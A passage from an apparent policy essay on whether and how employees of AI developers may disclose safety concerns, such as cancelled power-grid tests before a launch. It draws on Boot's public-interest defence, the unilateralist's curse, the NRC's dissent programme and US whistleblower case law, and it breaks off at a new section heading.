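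Bullock and Arnold interpret the silence differently, arguing that law often lags far behind new technology. They give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. At first it was unclear whether Napster's practices were legal. By the time courts had answered the question, new services had appeared that used slightly different technology. Courts initially found those services legal, but the Supreme Court reversed the relevant decisions in 2005. So for about six years, the lack of a final ruling against file-sharing services did not show that the law permitted them.

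The example proves less than Bullock and Arnold need. Copyright law already existed in 1999, and the courts had to work out how it applied to file sharing. There is no American statute on the length of AI tests for courts to interpret. A lag in the law also does not show what the law will eventually be. An insider who acts on the rule she expects legislators to make may find that they make a different one, or none. But the example does show that a missing prohibition is weak evidence of approval.

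Both readings can be correct, but about different decisions. Members of Congress know that AI companies choose their own release dates. They probably do not know that one company dropped its power-grid tests after a rival released a strong product, and they cannot have deliberately permitted something they never heard of. An insider who tells them about it is therefore hard to accuse of usurping their authority. The accusation fits better if she publishes the schedule just before a launch, hoping that an outcry will stop it.

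### Boot's public-interest defence

Boot accepts that leaking classified documents is presumptively wrong and would keep it illegal. But he proposes letting leakers plead a public-interest defence, much as a person who admits to an assault can plead self-defence. The defence would be too vague to use without an account of the public interest, so he spends much of his 2019 paper on one.

Boot builds his account of the public interest on a suggestion by the political philosopher Brian Barry. A lower speed limit may be against a woman's interests as a motorist but in her interests as the parent of small children. People occupy many such roles, and the only one they all share is that of a member of the public. Boot rejects defining the public interest as whatever benefits most people, because a majority can benefit from treating a minority badly. He also doubts that it is whatever a democratic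 procedure produces, since citizens can deliberate poorly.

On Boot's "civic account", people share an interest, as members of the public, in the conditions that allow each of them to form and pursue their own plans. These conditions include the rule of law, human rights and political accountability. More fundamental conditions count for more. Better roads, for instance, are in the public interest, but not if the only way to build them would contaminate the country's most important reservoir.

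Boot writes only about government secrets, but his account is easy to extend to the evaluator's case. People can hardly pursue their plans without electricity, so the public has an interest in it, whereas a company's wish to beat a rival is a private interest. Still, not every disclosure about the grid is justified, because the public also has an interest in people being able to rely on contracts, and Boot would count any especially serious harm to private interests against disclosure.

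The defence has three conditions. The leaker must reasonably have believed the information revealed grave wrongdoing that threatened the public interest, and that disclosing it would do more good than harm. She must have used other channels first, unless she reasonably believed they would fail or lead to reprisals, or the danger was imminent. She must have done what she could to limit the harm, for example by working with experienced journalists. If she fails the first condition, she has no defence. If she meets it but fails either of the others, Boot proposes that the court should normally reduce her sentence.

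Like Bouville, Boot does not require pure motives, but the leaker must actually have believed that the disclosure served the public. An official who leaks documents to impress his friends has no defence, even if the documents reveal something important.

### Boot's answer to reasonable disagreement

Near the end of his paper, Boot discusses the objection that troubles the evaluator most. Informed people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a secret policy threatens the public interest, so a government could dismiss the leaker's view as just another interpretation.

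Boot begins with cases that nobody seriously disputes, such as Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. These do not help the evaluator, whose case is disputed. His next point is more useful to her, and is close to Delmas's view of Snowden's leak. If citizens ought to debate a policy, disagreement about whether it is desirable is no reason to hide it. To use this argument, the evaluator would first have to show that the public is entitled to debate a private company's launch.

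Boot's last reply is that the leaker has to prove only that her belief was reasonable, so a court should not deny her the defence merely because the government reasonably weighs security and privacy differently. He adds that governments usually complain instead that the leaker misjudged how much harm the disclosure would do. If she was careless about that, she may lose the defence.

Boot's reply only partly fits the evaluator's dispute, because the reply is about values and the dispute may be about facts. She and her manager may agree on how bad a blackout would be and differ only about how much four more weeks of testing would reduce its probability. The reasonable-belief standard can cover both kinds of disagreement, provided she made her estimate carefully. But meeting that standard means only that she should not be punished, not that her estimate should prevail over her manager's.

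### The argument from numbers

Boot concedes that his defence would protect some people who disclose things they should have kept secret, but he thinks punishing reasonable mistakes would be worse, because it would frighten others into silence. This concession is more serious than it looks because modern AI companies are so large.

Suppose 500 employees know about an early launch that is in fact tolerable, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it intolerable. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If every employee feels free to disclose based on her own judgment, somebody will almost certainly disclose, even though about 495 of the 500 can be expected to judge correctly.

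Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. They consider cases where any of several agents could take an action that would significantly affect the others. If each agent relies on personal judgment, the action will happen more often than it should, even if they all care only about the common good, because the one who acts tends to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner has often overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

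An employee can reduce the problem by asking colleagues, but the benefit depends heavily on how she chooses them. The table uses the same 500 employees and the same independent 1% chance of error.

| Who must make the mistake before anyone discloses | Chance of a mistaken disclosure |
|---|---|
| Any one employee | 99% |
| Any two employees | 96% |
| Any five employees | 56% |
| One employee and a colleague she picked beforehand | At most 5% |

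An employee who searches the whole company for people who agree with her will probably find some, whether or not she is right, so she learns little from their agreement. She learns much more if she picks one well-informed colleague before she knows his opinion and he agrees, because he had only a 1% chance of making the same mistake. She should also count the people who looked at the evidence and disagreed.

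These figures depend on assumptions that are seldom quite true. Colleagues read the same documents and often share the same worries, so their mistakes are not independent. If all 500 employees would make the same mistake, the chance of a mistaken disclosure falls to 1%, but a colleague's agreement then adds no evidence that a judgment is right. A company may also tell far fewer people, and if only 20 employees know, the chance that at least one errs is about 18%. Most people who think a launch intolerable will also say nothing, because they could lose their jobs. If only one in ten of them would disclose, the chance of a mistaken disclosure among 500 employees drops from 99% to about 39%.

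The calculation also leaves out the disclosures that should happen. If a launch is intolerable and everyone waits for general agreement, perhaps nobody will speak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every group whose members can act alone. Someone who knows about the curse can allow for it by requiring stronger evidence before she acts when many others have seen the same facts and kept quiet. That would be sensible advice for the evaluator, but her colleagues' silence is not good evidence that they disagree with her if people at the company fear dismissal.

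The same argument counts against the managers. A manager who tells the evaluator to defer to the majority of her colleagues should also be willing to defer to the majority of his competitors. Any one of several developers can release a dangerous model, and the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. If five developers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging such a model safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 41%.

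### Disclosing facts and imposing a verdict

The unilateralist's curse is most serious when one person's act settles the matter. An employee who sabotages a training run imposes her judgment on everyone, but an evaluator who sends an agency the original schedule, the shortened one and the list of cancelled tests leaves the launch decision with the people who already held it. If she has misjudged the risk, the agency can read the documents and do nothing. So even if there is a 99% chance that somebody sends a mistaken report, the chance of a mistaken decision is much lower. The main harm is that officials spend time on mistaken reports, and there is some risk that the documents leak further.

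The distinction is less clear when the recipient is the public. A newspaper story about cancelled safety tests may force a company to postpone a launch before anyone has examined whether the tests mattered. The evaluator also chooses which facts to pass on, and can leave out the safeguard that persuaded her managers. To rely on this reply, she should include the facts that support her managers' decision and first send the documents to someone who can check them.

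People who would suffer in a blackout have their own claim to know about the risk, whether or not the evaluator's estimate is right. They cannot object to a danger or prepare for it if nobody tells them about it. Grid operators have an especially good claim, since they could strengthen their defences before the launch. But this claim does not extend to details that would help an attacker.

The managers' financial interest in an early launch also makes them poor judges of their own case. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects organisational incentives to favour people with the least cautious assessments unless strong safeguards prevent it. This weakens the managers' claim to deference, but the evaluator may not be impartial either. She may have a grievance, or have believed for years that AI development should stop. Or she may own shares that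 would rise after a successful launch, in which case speaking against it makes her more credible. Both sides have reason to want a third party to examine the dispute.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles dissent

Critics of disclosure can offer employees such an examination inside the organisation. The best-developed example is the Differing Professional Opinions programme at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants. The programme lets staff challenge an official position on technical, legal or policy grounds without alleging that anyone broke a rule. The commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the procedure.

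An employee normally first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor or the managers responsible for the position. If that fails, she submits a form. On it she states the official position and how hers differs, how urgent the matter is and how important for safety, and what could happen if the agency does not change its position. She also proposes alternatives and may suggest members for the review panel. If she wants to hide her identity, a manager can submit the form for her and relay messages.

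The programme's manager has ten business days to check that the complaint is eligible. He may then spend another ten trying to settle it informally. If the employee still disagrees, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three members, including someone from her list if she gave one. The chair usually comes from another office and can never be her immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the agency excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.

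The panel first agrees with the employee on a written summary of the issues, so that it answers the complaint she made. It then reads records, interviews people and, if necessary, consults outside experts. Her motives and qualifications should play no part in the review. The panel has 75 business days to send its conclusions to a senior official, usually the head of the office that issued the disputed document. That official has another 30 business days to decide. The panel's advice does not bind him, but he must give the employee a written decision with reasons.

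An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director or, in some offices, to the commissioners themselves. Contractors can use the programme but cannot appeal. The agency aims to finish the first stage in 135 business days, about six months, and an appeal in 77. When the case closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with redactions if necessary. She must keep doing her assigned work even if she loses, but she retains the right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress.

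This procedure answers much of the usurpation objection. After people with relevant expertise examine the employee's argument, someone with the authority to change the decision responds with reasons. She never has to make the decision herself. If the panel is independent and finds against her, Estlund's argument for deference has some force. It has less if the responsible official overrules a panel that agreed with her.

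### What evaluations of the programme found

The programme took a long time to reach this form. A review panel recommended an appeal stage and an agency-wide manager (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Report on the Differing Professional Views/Opinions Program at the NRC*, slides, 2002), and both now exist. The panel also advised the agency to reduce fear of retaliation, which has proved harder.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after raising objections. A quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before making a decision. The inspector general's office substantiated several of the claims about poor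 reviews. The other figures are self-reported, and people whose objections were rejected may be inclined to think nobody listened. But the agency's own report acknowledged that even the perception of reprisals could discourage staff from speaking.

Staff who have never used the programme are wary of it too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, surveys found that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through it. The Union is an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency, but the agency has also studied the problem. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes Renee Pedersen's 100-page internal study of reprisals. Pedersen had managed the dissent programme for many years. Congress later required the agency to report on how it was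 carrying out the recommendations that followed.

An internal review the same year collected more than 400 concerns about the agency's procedures for dissent. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reports that the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness. The tracking systems recorded nothing relevant to the other complaints, such as those about objectivity, so the data could not confirm or refute them. Harrison also compared the agency with others and recommended appointing an ombudsman to help settle disagreements informally, as NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer had done.

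The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to hold hearings, but an insider who thinks people are in danger needs a procedure that sometimes changes decisions in time to prevent harm.

*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which timing was a problem. One of two emergency diesel generators at a reactor in Arizona exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for ten days with only one generator, but the owner asked for permission to continue for 21 days and then for 62. Staff used the dissent programme to oppose the agency's approval. Under the current goals, a panel could take 75 business days (15 weeks) to write its report, by which time a 62-day permission would have expired.

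### Procedures at AI developers

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has an equivalent. OpenAI has said it runs an anonymous hotline, and in the 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of it. A hotline lets an employee raise a concern, but does not by itself entitle them to an independent panel, a reasoned decision or an appeal. A channel for reporting breaches also does not help the evaluator if the developer has promised only "appropriate" testing.

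Hastings-Woodhouse similarly distinguishes channels that only report dissent from those that try to resolve it. She recommends the second kind, modelled on the NRC's programme, for a possible government project to build artificial general intelligence. Members of an internal audit team could sit on the panels, and a surrogate could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. Private developers could adopt the same design, although a panel whose members all held company shares would be less independent than one that included outsiders.

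They would also have to make it much faster. The NRC's programme considers only positions the agency has already adopted, and a separate procedure handles objections to draft documents. The second model would suit a developer better, because an objection to a launch is most useful before the launch. For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, with longer halts needing approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. She accepts that someone could abuse the power to halt training in order to sabotage the project, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and reviewers must answer quickly. Even the weaker version, if applied to launches, would have given the evaluator an answer about the power-grid tests before the model was released,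 from someone other than the managers who cancelled them.

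## Why American private-sector law leaves these disclosures exposed

If a developer dismisses the evaluator for objecting to the two-week test, she can ask a court to find the dismissal unlawful. But she is an at-will employee, so she needs an exception to the at-will rule that covers her warning. Legislators and judges have written most of those exceptions for people who report violations of the law.

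### The steps of a retaliation claim

The law firm Seyfarth lists four things that an employee must show under New Jersey's whistleblower statute, and claims in other states follow much the same order. She must reasonably have believed that her employer was violating a law, a regulation or a "clear mandate of public policy", meaning a principle that a public authority has plainly laid down. She must also have blown the whistle in a way the statute covers, her employer must have punished her, and the disclosure must have caused the punishment.

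Causation is often the hardest of these to prove. Employers seldom admit to retaliating, so employees rely on timing, on how the company treated colleagues who kept quiet, and on changes in the employer's explanation. In California the employee only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the decision. The employer can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The Judicial Council of California's model verdict form, *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection*, calls this the "same decision" defence.

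The two sides in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang disagree about the company's reasons, which a court would consider only in these last steps. The court would first ask whether the three had made a protected disclosure. Under a statute that covers only reports of illegality, it might never reach the company's reasons.

The evaluator has the same difficulty. Her managers could admit in court that they dismissed her for complaining about the test and still win, because she had complained about something lawful.

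### What California's main statute covers

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a 2025 guide from the legal institute LawAI, calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for these developers' employees. *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses information that she has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a federal or state statute or regulation, or of a local rule.

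An employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with the power to investigate or correct the violation. She may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The list does not include newspapers or private evaluators such as METR. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which matters for people who test models. It also forbids employers from punishing her because they think she might make a disclosure.

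The reasonable-belief standard can protect people who misunderstand the law. The California Employers Association's *Debunking a Whistleblower Myth* (2026) describes the case of an employee named Contreras, who asked for a raise and gave his HR manager printed material about the state's Equal Pay Act. His employer, Green Thumb, dismissed him the next day for alleged insubordination. The jury found for Contreras even though he had misread the Act, which covers pay differences linked to sex, race or ethnicity and did not apply to his complaint.

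Contreras was wrong about what a law required, but he thought he was reporting a violation of it. The evaluator does not think her managers broke any law, so the standard does not cover her. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), describes the claim as retaliation for disclosing, or refusing to take part in, "an unlawful act".

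A complaint can be both a policy disagreement and a report of illegality. In a case against a college district, a trial judge told the jury that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" were not protected disclosures. According to Proskauer's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Cmty. Coll. Dist* (2012), a law firm's note on the appeal, the appeal court held this instruction was wrong. An employer therefore cannot defeat a report of a violation just by calling it a difference of opinion, but the evaluator still has to identify a violation.

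The appeal court approved two other instructions that could leave a careful insider unprotected. Under the first, reporting publicly known facts is not a protected disclosure. Under the second, neither is trying to find out whether a practice breaks the law. An evaluator who asks the company's lawyers whether a two-week test is legal may therefore have less protection than a colleague who asserts, on reasonable grounds, that it is illegal.

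### The federal patchwork

No federal statute protects whistleblowers throughout the private sector. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, often with different rules. LawAI cites laws protecting railway workers who report safety violations, employees of food companies, and people who complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety law. An employee with a claim under one of these statutes can usually complain to OSHA or sue in federal court.

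Some of the statutes protect warnings about lawful dangers. Bullock and Arnold point out that a railway worker is protected when reporting "hazardous safety or security conditions", even if no rule has been broken. Congress evidently thought railways could still be managed with such protection in place. But that protection does not extend to the evaluator, and the danger she fears would fall mainly on people outside her workplace. She has to rely on state law unless the facts involve something like fraud on investors, which securities law covers.

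When no statute protects a dismissed employee, state judges may recognise a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025) gives the example of an employer who dismisses someone for refusing to help fix prices. Three decisions show how judges have treated employees who instead warned about safety.

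### The salesman who was right about the pipe

George Geary had sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry for United States Steel since 1953. He came to believe that the company had not adequately tested a new high-pressure casing and that the casing endangered anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed, but kept objecting and eventually took the matter to a vice-president. The company re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it from the market. In July 1967 it dismissed Geary without notice.

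That is Geary's version. The company denied that he had caused any withdrawal and offered to prove that it had sold the casing for years without incident. But because the company had asked the courts to reject the claim before trial, the judges had to assume that Geary was telling the truth. In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania still decided by four votes to three that he had no claim.

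The majority saw only "a dispute over the merits of the new product". They thought the most natural inference was that Geary had "made a nuisance of himself" and that the company had dismissed him to keep order. They also counted the withdrawal against him, reasoning that a company that had accepted his warning was unlikely to punish him for it. This reasoning is not very convincing, because a manager can accept that a subordinate is right and still resent him for going to a vice-president.

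Geary also argued that he had acted in the public interest. The majority replied that most dismissed employees could claim good intentions. They accepted that an employee might have a claim if a dismissal violated a clear mandate of public policy, and distinguished his case from one in which a California union had dismissed an employee for refusing to commit perjury. They also noted that Geary was a salesman with no expert qualifications and no responsibility for judging safety. They said employers could abuse their power more seriously over employees who had to exercise "independent, expert judgment" about safety.

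Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought the decision put Geary in an impossible position. An employee has a legal duty to tell his employer what it would want to know about his work, so the company might have dismissed Geary for staying silent. Roberts also doubted that protecting such employees would burden employers, since on the facts the court had to assume, Geary had saved the company from selling a dangerous product.

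The decision also conflicts with De George's advice to take a warning up through the firm first. Geary did much of this, but the majority said the company could dismiss him partly because he had bypassed his immediate superiors. Aschenbrenner, who sent his security memo to OpenAI's board, would have met the same objection.

### The physician and the saccharin

Grace Pierce had the expertise that Geary lacked. In 1975 she directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical and was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop.

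Then, apparently on the marketing division's instructions, everyone on the team except Pierce decided to continue with the original formula. She objected in writing and told her supervisor that working on it would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project, and she resigned after coming to believe that the company was demoting her.

Pierce's resignation letter did not mention the dispute. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey still assumed in her favour that Ortho had dismissed her solely because of the dispute, but it ruled against her.

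The court held for the first time that a New Jersey employee could sue over a dismissal contrary to a clear mandate of public policy. Such a mandate might come from statutes, regulations or judicial decisions, and sometimes from a profession's code of ethics, but the employee had to identify a specific one. Pierce relied on the Hippocratic oath's promise never to do harm, which the court considered too general to forbid research that had not yet involved patients.

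Her own evidence weakened her case. When asked whether the formula was unsafe, she testified that she didn't know and that saccharin was controversial. Her lawyer conceded that she did not intend to ask a jury to decide whether the formula was safe. The court therefore saw "a difference in medical opinions", and wrote that "chaos would result" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued.

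The court also relied on oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ortho could not test the drug on people without first applying to the agency, which would have 30 days to refuse, so Pierce could not have harmed anyone by working on the application. The judges said the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had gone ahead.

Justice Pashman thought Pierce deserved a trial. He found the specific mandate his colleagues wanted in several codes of medical ethics, including the Declaration of Helsinki, under which investigators should stop non-therapeutic research if they judged that it might harm the subject. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on those codes. An employee who relies on the wrong text can evidently lose a case that might have gone to trial with better advice.

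Pierce's position was close to the evaluator's. Both wanted a delay of weeks or months, both were overruled under commercial pressure, and neither could show that harm would follow. The evaluator might do better by presenting evidence of a particular danger, since Pierce described only a controversy. She could also point out that no agency has to approve a model before its public release. The New Jersey judges could leave the safety question to the FDA, but if a court refuses to hear the evaluator, her managers may have the final say on safety. Still, the lack of a regulator does not give her the clear mandate that *Pierce* requires, and it probably means she has no regulation to cite either.

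### The inspector and the aircraft parts

Richard Green inspected parts for Ralee Engineering, which made fuselage and wing components for companies such as Boeing and Northrop. He alleged that from 1990 Ralee shipped parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained repeatedly to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but never to the government. Ralee changed its practice for Northrop, whose contract required it, but kept shipping defective parts to Boeing. Green began photocopying inspection reports as proof.

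In March 1991 Ralee closed its night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed Green and others who worked on it. It kept several of the shift's inspectors, some less experienced than Green. Green sued. Ralee argued that even if it had dismissed him for his complaints, the dismissal was lawful because no statute or constitutional provision specifically prohibited it.

In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), Section 1102.5 did not help Green, because at the time it covered reports to public agencies but not complaints to an employer. He had to base his claim on a public policy instead, and California courts accept one only if it is "tethered to" a constitutional or statutory provision. The majority of the Supreme Court of California found such a policy in federal aviation law. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to set minimum safety standards, and the agency's regulations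 required aircraft manufacturers to have inspection systems that also covered their suppliers' parts.

An imperfect connection was enough. The regulations imposed the duty on manufacturers such as Boeing, and it was unclear whether Ralee itself had broken them. Green had cited aviation law only in general terms, and the intermediate appeal court had found the key regulations through its own research. The majority held that Green did not have to prove an actual violation, only that Ralee had dismissed him for reporting "reasonably based suspicions" of one.

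This ruling revived Green's claim but did not decide it. He still had to prove at trial that Ralee had shipped the parts and had dismissed him for objecting, and the company could still argue that it dismissed him because orders had fallen.

### Why a regulation helps the dissenter

Geary and Green both told their employers that a product might hurt people. Green also had documents and an inspector's training, but the California ruling depended on the regulations. Congress and the FAA had already decided that aircraft parts must pass inspection, so the judges did not have to estimate the chance that a rejected part would cause a crash. Geary cited no comparable decision about the casing he had warned about. A judge who sided with him would have had to decide how much testing a pipe needs, just as a judge who sided with the evaluator would have to choose between six weeks of testing and two.

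A regulation also gives employers fair warning. The California majority said that no reasonable manufacturer could read the aviation rules and believe it was free to supply defective parts. American law has almost no rules on how long to test an AI model, so a developer can fairly say it had no warning that two weeks was too short.

The existence of a relevant rule can matter more than the size of the danger. The Supreme Court of New Jersey described two earlier cases from other states. A West Virginia bank employee won his case after being dismissed for trying to make his employer obey consumer credit laws. A Colorado nurse lost hers after being dismissed when she refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients. The statute she could cite contained only general principles about licensing nurses. Employees therefore need a rule that addresses the conduct that worries them,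 and working in a regulated industry is not enough.

Regulation can also hurt a dissenter when judges trust the regulator to catch the problem later, as happened to Pierce. Even then, a dissenter in a regulated industry can take her argument to an agency with the power to act on it. The evaluator may have no such agency, and her protection is weakest when her warning may be the only check on the company. A defender of the narrow rule could answer that legislators can protect such warnings without regulating the product, as California's have begun to do with SB 53. That answers the complaint that judges should have done more, but it doesn't help people dismissed before the legislators acted.

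A developer's own safety promises give whistleblowers little extra legal protection. The Supreme Court of California has repeated that a wrongful-discharge claim is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". If the evaluator's company promised six weeks of testing and did two, she could make a strong argument to her managers, but the promise would hardly help her in court unless a statute made it binding or the false promise broke some other law.

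### The judges' reasons for a narrow rule

Judges have defended the rule mainly by pointing to managers' need for discretion. The Pennsylvania majority observed that even a gifted employee may be useless to a company if he cannot work with his colleagues. It also worried that the constant threat of lawsuits would make employers afraid to judge their staff at all. This concern is reasonable in an AI company, where a manager may need to move a researcher who reopens every decision. But it is a much better reason to let managers overrule the evaluator than to let them dismiss her for objecting.

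The judges also feared suits by disgruntled staff. The Pennsylvania majority quoted a law professor, Lawrence Blades, who warned that jurors might sympathise with employees and believe invented stories of coercion. Roberts pointed out that Blades nevertheless favoured letting dismissed employees sue and thought courts could manage the problem of proof. Under the compromise in *Pierce*, an employee must identify a clear public policy, so a judge can dismiss a weak claim before trial without deciding who is right about the science.

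This screening can spare jurors questions they are poorly placed to answer. In the evaluator's case, they might otherwise have to decide whether four more weeks of testing would have reduced the chance of an attack by 0.3 or 0.5 percentage points. But a court could ask whether her belief in a serious danger was reasonable without deciding whether it was correct. Judges already do this with mistaken beliefs about the law, as in Contreras's case.

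The Californian judges emphasised a further reason, that elected legislators should make public policy. In an earlier case they had warned courts not to "mistake their own predilections for public policy". This reason resembles the objection that an insider overrides the legislature's choice, and like that objection it is weaker when legislators never considered the question.

Trade secrets played little part in the three decisions, although Pierce had signed a secrecy agreement. They matter much more in AI. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities might also help someone reproduce them. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

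Federal law has a narrower exception. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An evaluator who emails a secret to an official in confidence can therefore be immune if she suspects a violation, but open to a lawsuit if she suspects only recklessness. The worry about rivals cannot explain that difference, since the official is equally likely to pass the secret on in either case.

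### The cyberattack model under the rules of 2025

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold tested these rules against a hypothetical case. A company releases a weakly safeguarded model capable of serious cyberattacks and misrepresents its test results. The evaluators believe such attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. An employee reports the results in confidence to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold thought it "doubtful" that she would have any legal recourse.

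Suppose she works in California and made her disclosure to a recipient that section 1102.5 lists, and the company admits that it dismissed her for it. Her claim then depends on whether she had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation. The false public statements are her best hope, because they may have broken a law against deceiving customers or investors. But section 1102.5 would then protect her for reporting the false statements, not for reporting the danger.

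She could argue that the release itself was illegal. Bullock and Arnold concede that an enterprising prosecutor might successfully bring charges after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad. If a prosecutor could plausibly call the release a crime afterwards, an employee could perhaps reasonably believe beforehand that it was one. This argument is stronger than it may look, given how lenient the standard was in Contreras's case. But it works only if she held that belief when she made the report, and the company's lawyers would look for any message in which she called the release legal but reckless.

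The other routes are worse. None of the federal statutes for particular industries covers AI developers as such. A California court might, by analogy with *Green*, find a public policy in the laws against hacking, but those laws punish hackers and do not set testing requirements for developers whose products could help them. In New Jersey she could cite an engineering code of ethics, but she would have to find more specific language than Pierce did. In Pennsylvania her expertise would distinguish her from Geary, but she would still lack a clear mandate of public policy.

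She may also have signed a nondisclosure agreement. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but that an employee can seldom predict whether a court will refuse. A company can therefore deter her with a contract it might be unable to enforce.

### What retaliation costs

An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover a good deal. Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* lists reinstatement with back pay, compensation for actual losses, and civil penalties. The section's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer, so the compensation matters far more. The court may also order the employer to pay her legal fees.

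Many whistleblowers suffer losses that a later judgment may not repair. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, with the exact share uncertain because some case records are incomplete.

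| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

These figures do not give the evaluator's own odds. Beri and Baker sampled only well-known people whose reports had some success. Retaliation may have made some of them famous, which would push the figures up. People whose employers silenced them completely would never have reached the lists. Even a random sample of 30 would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the main figure. The share who lost their jobs is also far below the two thirds in the interviews that Bouville cites, which suggests the result depends heavily on whom researchers sample.

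The cases also differ from hers in kind. About 43% involved government bodies, where different employment rules apply. The most common subject was fraud, and only a fifth concerned safety violations. Most of these whistleblowers could therefore allege something more definite than bad judgment, yet more than half suffered retaliation.

At least 43% of the people in the sample feared retaliation before they reported. The sample includes only people who reported, so it cannot show how many other employees had the same fear and said nothing.

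## Laws and bills that protect warnings of danger

An evaluator who thinks a launch is lawful but dangerous needs a law that protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a danger. Congress passed such a law for federal civil servants decades ago, and New York and Illinois now have laws with much the same wording that cover private employers. California protects some warnings about AI catastrophes. Several federal proposals would have given AI workers broader protection, but none had become law by early December 2026.

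### The standard for federal employees

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, whose protections for whistleblowers the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened. A federal agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or gross waste of public money. The same protection covers evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reports such a danger does not also have to identify a law that was broken.

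The whistleblower's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could have reached the same conclusion from the essential facts she knew or could easily have found out. She may tell almost anyone, including a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs.

Congress also tried to exclude ordinary policy arguments from protection. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(a)(2)(D), which it added in 2012, a protected disclosure does not include a communication about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure is evidence of one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

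Suppose an aviation agency moves money from inspections to new software. The law does not protect an inspector who says the software is a waste of time, because he is arguing about policy. If he says the cuts will leave aircraft with cracked wings in service, the exception can protect him, because he is reporting a danger as well as criticising a lawful decision. Congress thus accepted that a decision can be lawful and within an official's discretion but still dangerous enough to report.

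### An error that reasonable people can debate

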